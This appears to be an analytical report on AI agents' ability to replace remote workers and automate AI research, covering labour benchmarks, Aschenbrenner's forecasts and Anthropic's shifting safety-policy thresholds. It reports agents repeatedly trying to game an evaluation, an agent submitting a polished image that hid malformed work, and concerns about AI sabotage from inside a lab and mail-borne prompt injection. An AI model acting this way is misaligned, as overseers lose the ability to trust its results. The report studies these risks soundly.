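Brand and Burnham compared the index with two other tests of valuable office work, GDPval from OpenAI and APEX-Agents from the company Mercor.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 past freelance projects | 480 tasks devised by bankers, consultants and lawyers | 1,320 tasks devised by experts in 44 occupations |
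| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Files the agent receives | Only those it needs | Those it needs, mixed with many it does not | Only those it needs |
| What counts as success | Evaluators would accept the work as at least as good as the freelancer's | An AI grader finds that the answer meets a list of criteria | Experts prefer the AI's work to a professional's or call it a tie |
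| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

In the same month, the best systems matched or beat professionals on three-quarters of GDPval's tasks and on one in 25 of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing. The Remote Labor Index only includes projects whose results evaluators can see or hear in a web viewer, so it leans towards 3D models, video and design, where AI systems were weak, and leaves out back-end programming, where they are strong. For that reason, it probably understates what agents could do across all remote work. But it also leaves out tutoring, project management and anything else that involves dealing with a client or a team, which would make agents look better than they are.

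Brand and Burnham concluded that even very high scores on all three benchmarks would not mean agents could replace whole jobs. In each test, the agent gets one complete instruction and hands in one result. In real work, clients change their minds, and employees spend part of the week working out what the task should be. Brand and Burnham expected agents that scored highly to change office work as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time on execution and more on planning, delegating and checking.

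A newer model is not always better at office work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, which ranks models against one another. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 44% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol. But Astra led by 69% to 60% on a set of business workflows from the software company Zapier. A company that had built a job around the older model would have to check each part of that job before switching.

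Employers also have no simple rule for choosing which work to hand over. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects get longer, so employers cannot just give agents the short projects and keep the long ones for people. The agents could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

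Sending every project to the agent first would be expensive. Suppose a client lets Fable 5 spend its full $150 cap on every project in the index and pays a freelancer whenever it fails. If the projects it completes are of average value, the client saves 15.8% of $633, or about $100 per project, for an average net loss of about $50. Most runs cost less than the cap, which reduces the loss, but the client also has to check the work. A client who sent only suitable projects could come out well ahead, but learning which projects are suitable is a form of schlep.

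### Access and accountability

An employee with ordinary access can read confidential mail, change records and commit the company to payments. Employers control that risk through references, contracts, the threat of dismissal and the courts, none of which works on software. An agent that reads incoming mail can also be misled by instructions that a stranger has hidden in a message. A trick that works on one copy of the agent may work on every copy, whereas a company's staff are unlikely to all fall for the same email.

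Kannegieter put the problem in terms of reliability. He wrote that nobody would get into a self-driving car that was right only 90% of the time, and that companies using AI for high-stakes decisions have people supervise it because models make things up. He worried most about an agent that builds further work on its own fabrications.

One project in the Remote Labor Index shows how a client could miss such a fabrication. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might well have paid for it.

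Companies do not fully trust people either. New staff start with limited permissions, a second person approves large payments, and auditors check a sample of the accounts. An employer could treat an agent the same way, and checking work usually takes much less time than doing it. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators needed 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project, though they could compare it with a professional's finished version, which an employer would not have.

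For now, people have to do the checking. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models it was far too lenient, and it had the same trouble with professional software as the agents it was judging. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 6.25% and 8.33%.

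Ordinary management can therefore contain much of the risk. But a company that restricts permissions, adds approval steps and assigns a person to review the output has redesigned its workflow, which the drop-in worker was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The parts of a job that are left over

As with onboarding, part of the difficulty is unwritten knowledge. Kannegieter quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang and the journalist Arjun Ramani, who were constantly surprised by how many questions had no good answer on the internet or in books, although some expert could answer them immediately. A master chef may not be able to explain how they cook a dish. Kannegieter raises this mainly as a shortage of training data, but it is also a problem for an employer who wants to replace one person and change nothing else, because colleagues may depend on what that person knows without realizing it.

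New human employees also lack this knowledge and learn it by asking. An agent with a Slack account could do the same, if it recognised what it did not know. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 often guessed when they should have asked. None of the three tests in the table measures whether an agent asks when it should, because each supplies the necessary information in advance.

Economists also object that the tasks within a job depend on each other. Two tasks are complementary if doing more of one makes the other more valuable. For example, a lawyer's drafting is worth more when someone knows which terms the client will accept. If an agent takes over one task, the person who does the other becomes more productive and may become harder to replace.

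If an agent takes over a share *s* of a job's hours at negligible cost and a person does the rest, that person's output can rise by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − *s*). The limit is five times at 80% and twenty times at 95%, and at 100% the company no longer needs the person. An employer with a fixed amount of work would cut staff long before full automation, without any agent filling a whole job. Where the amount of work can grow, the last few percentage points of automation are worth far more than the first few. Complementary tasks are therefore a good reason to expect modest gains from partial automation, but they also support Aschenbrenner's expectation of a late jump, the "sonic boom", provided that agents eventually cover every task.

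Freelance earnings so far look like partial automation. Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. In professional services where experts add AI to an established field, volume rose by 72% and earnings by 22%. Upwork earns money when clients hire people, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the freelancers who adopted AI early may already have been better than the rest. Still, the figures are consistent with AI making simple production cheaper while judgement remains scarce.

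Jobs are also changing. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes people who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation and then keep some of those tasks. OpenAI suggests that if this continues, jobs could become broader while their titles stay the same. An agent trained to do a marketing manager's job as it was in 2024 might then no longer fit the role.

### Criticism of the worker image

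Some readers of Aschenbrenner thought it was a mistake to picture AI as a worker. They worried that laboratories trying to replace employees may give AI systems more independence than the work requires, and therefore more ways to cause harm. They preferred researcher Eric Drexler's proposal to organise AI as a collection of services that each perform a limited task on request. For example, a company that needs its accounts prepared may not need an AI accountant that joins meetings and pursues projects for weeks.

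Others thought the image of a drop-in worker got companies' needs wrong. In their view, a role is a bundle of tasks that fits one person's working week, and companies created roles because only people could do the work. So a manager who waits for an AI that can fill a role may never ask what the company needs done, which would slow adoption.

Combining these abilities in one agent has advantages. Office software, permissions and meetings are designed for people, so a company has much less to rebuild if the agent can act like a person. The critics grant that people often get more from a model when they treat it as a near-equal. Separate services also need someone to coordinate them and decide what to do when a project runs into surprises. If that coordinator is an AI, it will be much like the worker the critics wanted to avoid.

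Developers already use this image to sell products. One is Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which scored 4.17% on the Remote Labor Index with Claude Opus 4.6. The best version of Manus, marketed as a general-purpose agent, scored 2.92%. Upwork's agent, Uma, is closer to Drexler's idea. It works within a single platform and helps clients write job descriptions and conduct interviews.

In *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026) interviewed Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, who described companies dividing jobs into small units of work and sharing these between agents and flexible human workers. He pointed out to her that one would expect Upwork's chief executive to say this. Brown also reported that clients' agents had started posting job advertisements on Upwork for tasks they could not complete, so far without much success. An agent that subcontracts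 is some way from the independent worker of 2024, though a human manager who needed a floor plan might also hire someone to draw it.

The idea of a drop-in worker is a reasonable way to ask when a company could skip the redesign. It is a poorer guide to what a laboratory should build or a company should buy, because many useful systems would never pass for an employee.

### Adoption and earnings

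The share of American companies using AI has grown steadily, from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, according to the US Census Bureau's survey. The measure is loose, since it counts a shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot the same as a bank that has automated a department.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. The Stanford economist Nick Bloom, who sits on Upwork's advisory council, describes a similar result from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, in which most firms reported little measurable impact from AI.

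Consumers have adopted generative AI faster than companies have. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), it reached about 53% of the population within three years, sooner than the personal computer or the internet did. The report estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year of value from it beyond what they pay. People can use a chatbot without reorganising anything, so their faster adoption supports Aschenbrenner's premise that integration is what holds business use back.

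Some employers say they are cutting staff because of AI. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 such job cuts in the first half of 2026. That is a small share of a US workforce of more than 150 million. The companies also chose which reason to give, and investors may prefer AI to falling sales as an explanation. A cut that a company blames on AI does not show that an agent now does the job.

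AI has brought some people more work on Upwork, where an agent could most easily take a person's place. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. It also finds that demand is shifting between kinds of freelance work, so other kinds of projects may be losing work.

These figures show value growing through gradual integration, with no sign yet of a jump. Aschenbrenner expected this pattern for as long as systems were intermediate, and an agent that fails on five out of six freelance projects is clearly intermediate. But someone who expects no jump at all would have predicted the same figures. McKinsey's results fit his account slightly less well, because large companies adopted agents much faster than they began to see any effect on earnings. Agents that could not fully replace workers apparently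 still needed plenty of schlep.

Even if he is right about individual jobs, a boom might not be visible across the whole economy. Agents could produce acceptable logos and sound effects before they could produce acceptable floor plans. If agents become good enough at different times in different trades, hundreds of small jumps spread over several years would add up to a fairly smooth curve. A single large jump would need one improvement that made agents adequate for many trades at once. Learning to check their own work reliably might be such an improvement, since Mazeika and colleagues traced failures in fields as different as architecture, game development and web development to agents that could not tell when their work was wrong.

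## What an automated AI researcher had to be able to do

An AI laboratory that automates its own research avoids most of the trouble an insurer would have with a new agent, because it built the agent, can rearrange its own workflows, and has no client to win over. In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner described an AI researcher's job as reading the machine-learning literature and coming up with new questions or ideas, implementing experiments to test them, interpreting the results, and repeating. He called this "fairly straightforward, in the grand scheme of things", and thought, based on simple extrapolation, that AI could easily match or surpass the best researchers by the end of 2027.

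Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks research at a leading laboratory into more than sixty tasks in six categories, a method economists often use to study automation. Some tasks belong to Aschenbrenner's loop, such as writing experiment code, but others fall outside it, such as watching a training run for signs of trouble, keeping a large cluster of chips healthy, and keeping a public service stable. A researcher may also have to coordinate five projects at once, in a million lines of code, without a clear criterion for success. Epoch AI rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement, and called the ratings quite subjective.

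A list of what human researchers do can also include tasks an automated researcher wouldn't need to do. Epoch AI points out that agents with other ways of communicating might never need to write a memo summarising their findings.

### Why he thought the job could be automated

Researchers can do all of this work on a computer. Aschenbrenner contrasted it with biology research, which might need physical laboratory work and experiments on people. In a footnote, he inferred that AI might start rapidly improving itself before it could help anyone make an extreme biological weapon, so the world could not count on a biological "warning shot" first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, makes a similar comparison. An agent can change a training method, observe the result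 and keep what works, while advances in biology may depend on slower and noisier feedback from the physical world.

AI research can be done almost entirely on a computer, though a technician occasionally has to replace a broken part. But this removes only one obstacle to automating it. Floor plans and short animations are also made entirely on a computer, and agents still fail at most freelance projects of that kind.

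Aschenbrenner also argued that some of the biggest breakthroughs of the past decade were "straightforward and hacky". His examples included normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network to keep them in a manageable range, and residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, so the layer computes f(x) + x instead of f(x). He also cited the Chinchilla scaling laws, which led laboratories to train models on far more data for their size. He said these came from fixing a bug in earlier work.

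A programmer can add a residual connection in one line, but many other one-line changes look just as plausible and achieve nothing. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) starts from the problem that many promising ideas don't work, and that researchers can normally find this out only by implementing them. The simplicity of past breakthroughs is therefore good evidence that AI could implement the next one, but poor evidence that AI would identify it beforehand. Simplicity does help with the search, because a system can try many small changes with few resources.

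Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* may offer a better argument for the same conclusion. It says that field-changing ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Anthropic sells the model that would do this work, so it has an interest in the claim. But if the claim is right, Aschenbrenner chose his examples from the least typical part of the job, and an AI could contribute a great deal without inventing anything like the residual connection.

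In another footnote, Aschenbrenner adds that AI researchers will find it easy to train models for this job because they know it particularly well, and that laboratories have huge incentives to do so. The laboratories have behaved as he expected. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, reports that researchers at the top companies worry about automating their own job above all others, and that these companies increasingly treat better programming and AI research as a top priority.

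The forum post *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* draws a less encouraging conclusion from the same incentives. If laboratories are always trying to automate AI research, they have probably already made the easy gains, and any delay reflects real difficulty, whereas an insurance office may be slow to automate because nobody has tried very hard.

### Interns and Alec Radfords

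Unlike a drop-in remote worker, which has to be adequate at many jobs, an automated AI researcher needs to do only one, but Aschenbrenner wanted it to match the best people who do that job. He told readers to picture 100 million copies of Alec Radford, the researcher behind many of OpenAI's most important advances, rather than 100 million junior software engineering interns, which he expected within a couple of years anyway.

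His own anecdote about an intern at a leading laboratory shows why this matters. The intern kept suggesting experiments, and a senior researcher kept replying that they were unnecessary because he could already predict the results. Years of trying things out had taught the senior researcher what would work. A laboratory with a million such interns could do any experiment it liked but would still depend on a few senior people to choose which ones to run.

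The copies would not all have to be as productive as Radford. Aschenbrenner assumes that a million times more research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, so a great deal of that effort could be wasted. But the copies would have to direct themselves, because no human staff could supervise 100 million of them.

He also credited the copies with advantages that no human team has. They could read every machine-learning paper ever written, think deeply about every experiment the laboratory had run, and learn from one another in parallel. They could keep the entire codebase in context and spend the equivalent of decades checking it for bugs. The laboratory would onboard one and copy it, instead of training 100 million people. The copies could share context, perhaps by giving each other direct access to their internal numerical states, and they would work day and night without office politics.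 Before long, they would produce a smarter model to replace them.

The claim about copying is the safest, since anyone can copy software. But copying has a drawback specific to research. Scientists pursue different ideas partly because their training and hunches differ, and sometimes one is right about something the others have dismissed. Copies of a single model are more likely to share a hunch. Chan and colleagues note that even human researchers duplicate each other's efforts as their numbers grow.

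### The last part of the job

The limit on partly automated office jobs applies to research too. If AI does 70 hours of a 100-hour project instantly, the researcher still has 30 hours of work left and finishes at most about 3.3 times faster. If AI does 90 hours, the limit rises to ten times. Aschenbrenner thought the last 10% of the job might be particularly hard to automate.

He accepted the economists' reasoning behind this limit, but his argument concerned one small occupation and did not depend on automating other work, such as cutting hair. His best guess was that the remaining, harder tasks would delay full automation by a couple of years, and he gave a slower schedule to allow for this. The last column of this table applies the arithmetic above to his figures.

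| Period | State of automation | Pace of progress | Working time AI would have to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | An early automated engineer with blind spots in other areas | 1.5 to 2 times | 33 to 50% |
| 2027/28 | Early automated researchers that can do more than 90% of the job | 3 times or more | 67% or more |
| 2028/29 | Full automation, leading to superintelligence | 10 times or more | 90% or more |

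The estimate in the middle row is more cautious than it looks. Automating 90% of the work could speed it up at most tenfold, but Aschenbrenner expected only about threefold because of the remaining human bottlenecks and the difficulty of coordinating a giant organisation of AI researchers. In the 100-hour example, a threefold speed-up means finishing in 33 hours. People still need 10 of those hours, which leaves 23 for work that used to take 90. The automated part therefore has to run only about four times faster, which is a modest demand even though faster thinking doesn't shorten the time experiments take to run.

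The arithmetic assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. A laboratory with cheap labour might test fifty ideas instead of debating which five to test, and could then exceed the limit if it had enough chips to run them all. Anthropic makes a related argument that even if its models never develop good research taste, people who spend most of their time setting direction can each steer far more work than before.

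But the limit can also be too generous. If someone spends the ten human hours deciding what the project is about, a bad decision wastes the other ninety.

Aschenbrenner expected AI to improve unevenly across the job. By the time a system matched people at its worst skill, it would already be far better than they were at coding and other skills that are easier to train. If so, difficulty automating the last 10% of the job would delay the acceleration but make it more abrupt once AI could do that part too. Chan and colleagues report that there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

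### Whole research projects

Most tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve, such as the time it takes to train a small model, and a program scores the result. Agents have beaten human experts at some of these tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents working on many parts of AI development, from training code to the software that runs on chips, but says it is unclear whether self-improving systems can make frontier research itself more efficient.

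In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to test the judgments that the scored tasks leave out, such as which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle a question, and when to give up and start again. Developers had already submitted AI-written papers to blind peer review. In 2025, one of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above a conference workshop's acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because reviewers at AI conferences are overworked and inconsistent, and a developer can easily submit many papers and mention only the successful ones.

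They call their own method a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public, and the people who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer as if they were reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent cannot look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The team used two papers. For one, the agent had to find out whether changes to a language model's weights could separate, measure and control its personality traits. For the other, it had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made the model less accurate, but not when the data changed without reducing accuracy. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 in credits for calling AI models, GPU time and web access. Each could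 also delegate work to subagents and request reviews from a subagent and three outside AI tools.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Apart from logistics, people intervened to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

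The human experts still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the alarm project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called that inference "a huge leap".

The agents started well, with hypotheses that both reviewers recognised as similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested them on small datasets, many of them artificial or hand-picked, and dropped them when the results disappointed. In the alarm project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. In the personality project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

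The agents had good reason to know that their work was poor, unlike many of the agents on freelance projects, so checking it was not the main problem. The subagent that reviewed their drafts never accepted one, and it raised many of the human experts' objections. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not find a better approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide a training signal for better research. They cannot tell whether theirs was reliable, though, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about these two papers.

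The agents made poor use of the advantages on Aschenbrenner's list. Although they could work without tiring, they left more than half of their AI credits unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. They could have read the whole literature, but their papers had 16 and 36 references, compared with 52 and 69 in the human versions. They also forgot instructions as the days went on, and both papers ran over the page limit.

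The team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This agent did find a real dataset to work with, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left for writing the paper.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Before the experiment, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. By that standard, the agents were better engineers than expected. The human authors had taken months, but lack of time hardly explains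 the failure of agents that stopped early. A stronger model might do better, but the team could not test one from Anthropic because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

An even more important question is whether a laboratory needs this kind of originality. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a well-defined score. If it is mostly improving scores, agents could automate much of the work that advances AI even if NeurIPS reviewers keep rejecting the agents' papers.

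An experiment at Anthropic shows what agents can do when there is such a score. The question was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves.

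The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the benefit disappeared when Anthropic applied the winning method to its production models, that the agents repeatedly tried to game the evaluation, and that Anthropic considered the task unusually easy to automate. Even so, the agents chose their own hypotheses and succeeded at this task. They had a score that quickly showed whether an idea had worked, which seems to have provided much of what the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked.

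### Research judgement

Aschenbrenner thought AI systems could easily acquire superhuman intuitions about experiments. They would have read all the literature, and a laboratory could train them to predict the outcomes of millions of experiments. Later studies suggest that training on experimental outcomes helps more than reading the literature.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* tested whether models could predict which of two competing ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of early 2025, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than random guessing, even when a system retrieved relevant papers for them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that training on past results could help smaller models match or outperform frontier models. Its data come only from language processing,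 and it does not yet show how much the forecasts help anyone choose ideas.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), from Amazon and four universities, tested experience more directly. The researchers collected over 2,600 records of experiments that had used more than 171,000 GPU hours across nine research settings. They gave models knowledge drawn from earlier experiments and asked the models to rank new experiments in the same setting. This raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match. With the same number of experiments, the best improvement agents found was 15.8% larger when they used these predictions, or 11.6% larger when the knowledge came from other settings. Adding such knowledge could help more than switching models or having the model reason for longer.

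These results favour Aschenbrenner's argument in the long run, since a laboratory can give every copy the records of all its experiments. They also mean that the intuition takes more resources to acquire than he implied, because somebody has to run those experiments first.

Anthropic tested judgement at a smaller scale, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so a score of 50% would not mean parity with people. The increase between models is more informative than either score,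 although both scores depend on Claude as judge.

Research judgement includes recognising a dead end as well as choosing a good next step. The agents in the shadow evaluations made local corrections by rerunning experiments and adding checks, but they never abandoned an approach and started over. Anthropic still counts recognising dead ends among the strengths of its human researchers, along with choosing problems and knowing which results to trust.

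### What AI researchers expect

Researchers drew a similar distinction in interviews before these tests existed. In *Automation of AI R&D*, published two months after Aschenbrenner's essays, Owen (2024) reports that participants thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They correctly expected coding to be automated first, by better assistants and then by autonomous agents. Experts in older surveys had answered a much less demanding question. According to *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a large share of them thought AI would probably be able to automate AI research this century.

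Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a gradual path on which AI first speeds up people's work, then handles parts of a project by itself, and finally completes whole cycles of research. Fifteen distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with them to be harder.

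Two of the interviewees said the hard part was validation, because a model can produce any number of ideas but has to tell the good ones from the bad. A PhD student said this might be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Human experts still struggle with the same judgement after decades of practice.

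The interviewees disagreed about how large the remaining obstacles were. Most of those at leading companies saw a fairly clear path of incremental improvement, while academics more often expected to need a conceptual breakthrough. One company researcher said that colleagues had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and some participants noted that companies have investors to impress. Academics who share the company researchers' view also tend to leave universities for the companies, which partly explains the split. The sample is also biased, since only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part.

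Several interviewees named METR's time horizon as the measure to watch. One thought AI might need another five doublings to reach 40 hours. METR has since measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which leaves fewer than one and a half doublings. But Epoch AI warns that the benchmarks behind this measure leave out many of the tasks and complexities of research, and in the shadow evaluations, agents managed days of engineering without answering the question they were given. An AI could therefore reach 40 hours and still need a person to tell it which project to start.

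Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, close to the dates in Aschenbrenner's slower schedule. Most such forecasts extend trends in work that is easy to score. If these do too, they are more useful for predicting when AI will automate the engineering than when it will choose experiments as well as Alec Radford.

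## How AI laboratories defined and tested for the same milestone

A laboratory that has promised stronger safeguards once AI has automated AI research must define that point more precisely than a forecaster needs to. Anthropic made such a promise on 15 October 2024, days after Amodei's essay appeared, when it revised the safety rules it had set itself a year earlier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. It also lists "capability thresholds", abilities that oblige the company to strengthen those safeguards.

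A new threshold concerned AI research and development (AI R&D). A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of "an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", or dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. Anthropic worried that AI might then advance faster than anyone could assess its dangers. It also thought the threshold might give early warning that AI could automate research in other fields.

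### A junior researcher who works remotely

The words "remote-only" in Anthropic's test connect the two concepts of 2024, because the test describes a drop-in remote worker whose only job is AI research. A system that passed would be a modest example of either concept, because it would not have to do any other job and, as a researcher, would only have to match the least experienced people on the staff. That is far below Aschenbrenner's standard, Alec Radford, and copies of such a system would still need senior people to choose their experiments.

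A low bar makes sense for a safety rule, because a company needs time to improve its security and should start before it has a million automated researchers as capable as Alec Radford. The bar is also higher than it sounds. "Fully automate" rules out a model that does 95% of the job and leaves the rest to a colleague, and the junior staff of a leading laboratory are more skilled than the average programmer.

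Anthropic planned to judge whether a model had reached the milestone by its performance on representative tasks. These tasks would not show whether the model could develop into a senior researcher, though companies hire junior researchers partly for what they will be able to do in three years.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), written for a wider audience, describes the threshold more loosely, as the point at which a model can "independently conduct complex AI research tasks typically requiring human expertise". The Claude agents that beat two human researchers at weak-to-strong supervision arguably meet that description, although nobody would say they could do a researcher's whole job.

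### Two years of progress in one

To define dramatic acceleration, Anthropic needed a figure for ordinary progress. It estimated that between 2018 and early 2024, the compute used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms were worth a further factor of 2.8. It added a factor of 3 for improvements that developers make after training:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year

At a rate of 35-fold a year, effective compute grows 1,225-fold in two years, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The threshold would apply if Anthropic observed or projected that the effective training compute of the world's most capable model would grow about 1,000-fold in a single year.

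In Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude (OOMs), Anthropic's estimate of ordinary progress is about 1.5 OOMs a year, and its threshold is about 3. His own trends total only 1 OOM a year because he did not count unhobbling. Anthropic roughly accounts for unhobbling with a factor of 3, or about half an OOM a year, which is consistent with his guess that it matters about as much as chips or algorithms.

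Anthropic called the factor of 3 an informal estimate. If the true factor were 2, ordinary progress would be about 24-fold a year, or about 550-fold over two years, and the threshold would be roughly half as high. The calculation also doesn't account for the cause of the growth, so a laboratory that bought far more chips than usual could reach 1,000-fold without any help from AI. Anthropic corrected this in later versions.

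A doubling of the pace is modest compared with what Aschenbrenner predicted in "Situational Awareness". It corresponds to a point near the start of his schedule, when he expected only early automated engineers.

### The trouble with ruling a model out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that March, split the threshold into AI R&D-4, for automating the junior researcher, and AI R&D-5, for dramatic acceleration. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to have security that could stop non-state thieves from stealing a model. It also had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them. AI R&D-5 required at least enough security to stop states as well.

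The split was sensible because a company could automate its junior researchers without doubling its pace. The levels also carry different risks. In a May 2025 note, Anthropic explained that its main concern at AI R&D-4 was AI systems sabotaging its work from the inside, which does not require anyone to steal a model.

To test for either level, Anthropic first checked whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours. A model that failed could not have automated a researcher either, so Anthropic could stop testing. The policy also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it.

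A test based on tasks of 2 to 8 hours worked while models were weak. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, so the test could no longer provide much evidence. Anthropic had to judge directly whether the model could do the job.

In a note of 10 February on its policy page (2026), Anthropic stated that Opus 4.6 does not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It acknowledged that ruling the threshold out with confidence is "becoming increasingly difficult" and takes judgements "more subjective than we would like". When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It therefore did much of the work that AI R&D-4 would have required without declaring that a model had reached it. This was a reasonable way to handle a doubtful case, and close to what its own rule on the burden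 of proof required.

### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the comparison to a junior researcher. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the working test for automated AI R&D was whether a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

The rewrite also changed the purpose of the thresholds by separating the safeguards Anthropic planned to adopt whatever its rivals did from stricter ones it recommended to the whole industry but would not promise to adopt alone. It reasoned that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. That argument explains the weaker promises, but not why Anthropic needed to drop its junior-researcher test, which measured its own models, just as it was finding it hard to rule out that they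 could pass.

In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI gives the rewrite a mixed review. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, but worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Version 3.0 was ambiguous, because compressing two years into one could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or only doubling the productivity of the people working on it. In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean growth of about 81-fold in one year, the same as two ordinary years (9 × 9). Anthropic noted that doubling researchers' productivity need not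 double progress, because doubling research inputs doesn't necessarily double the output.

Anthropic also brought back a test about replacing people and made it much harder to meet. Models would now have to be able to substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. This is close to Aschenbrenner's automated researcher, because those staff include the senior people who choose the experiments.

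| Version | What a model would have to replace | How much progress would have to speed up |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An entry-level, remote-only researcher | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one, or about 1,000-fold growth in effective compute |
| March 2025 | The same, as AI R&D-4 | Dramatic acceleration, as AI R&D-5 |
| February 2026 | No test | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
| April 2026 | All research scientists and engineers | Twice the rate expected without significant help from AI |
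| July 2026 | The same | Also twice the fastest sustained rate achieved without significant help from AI |

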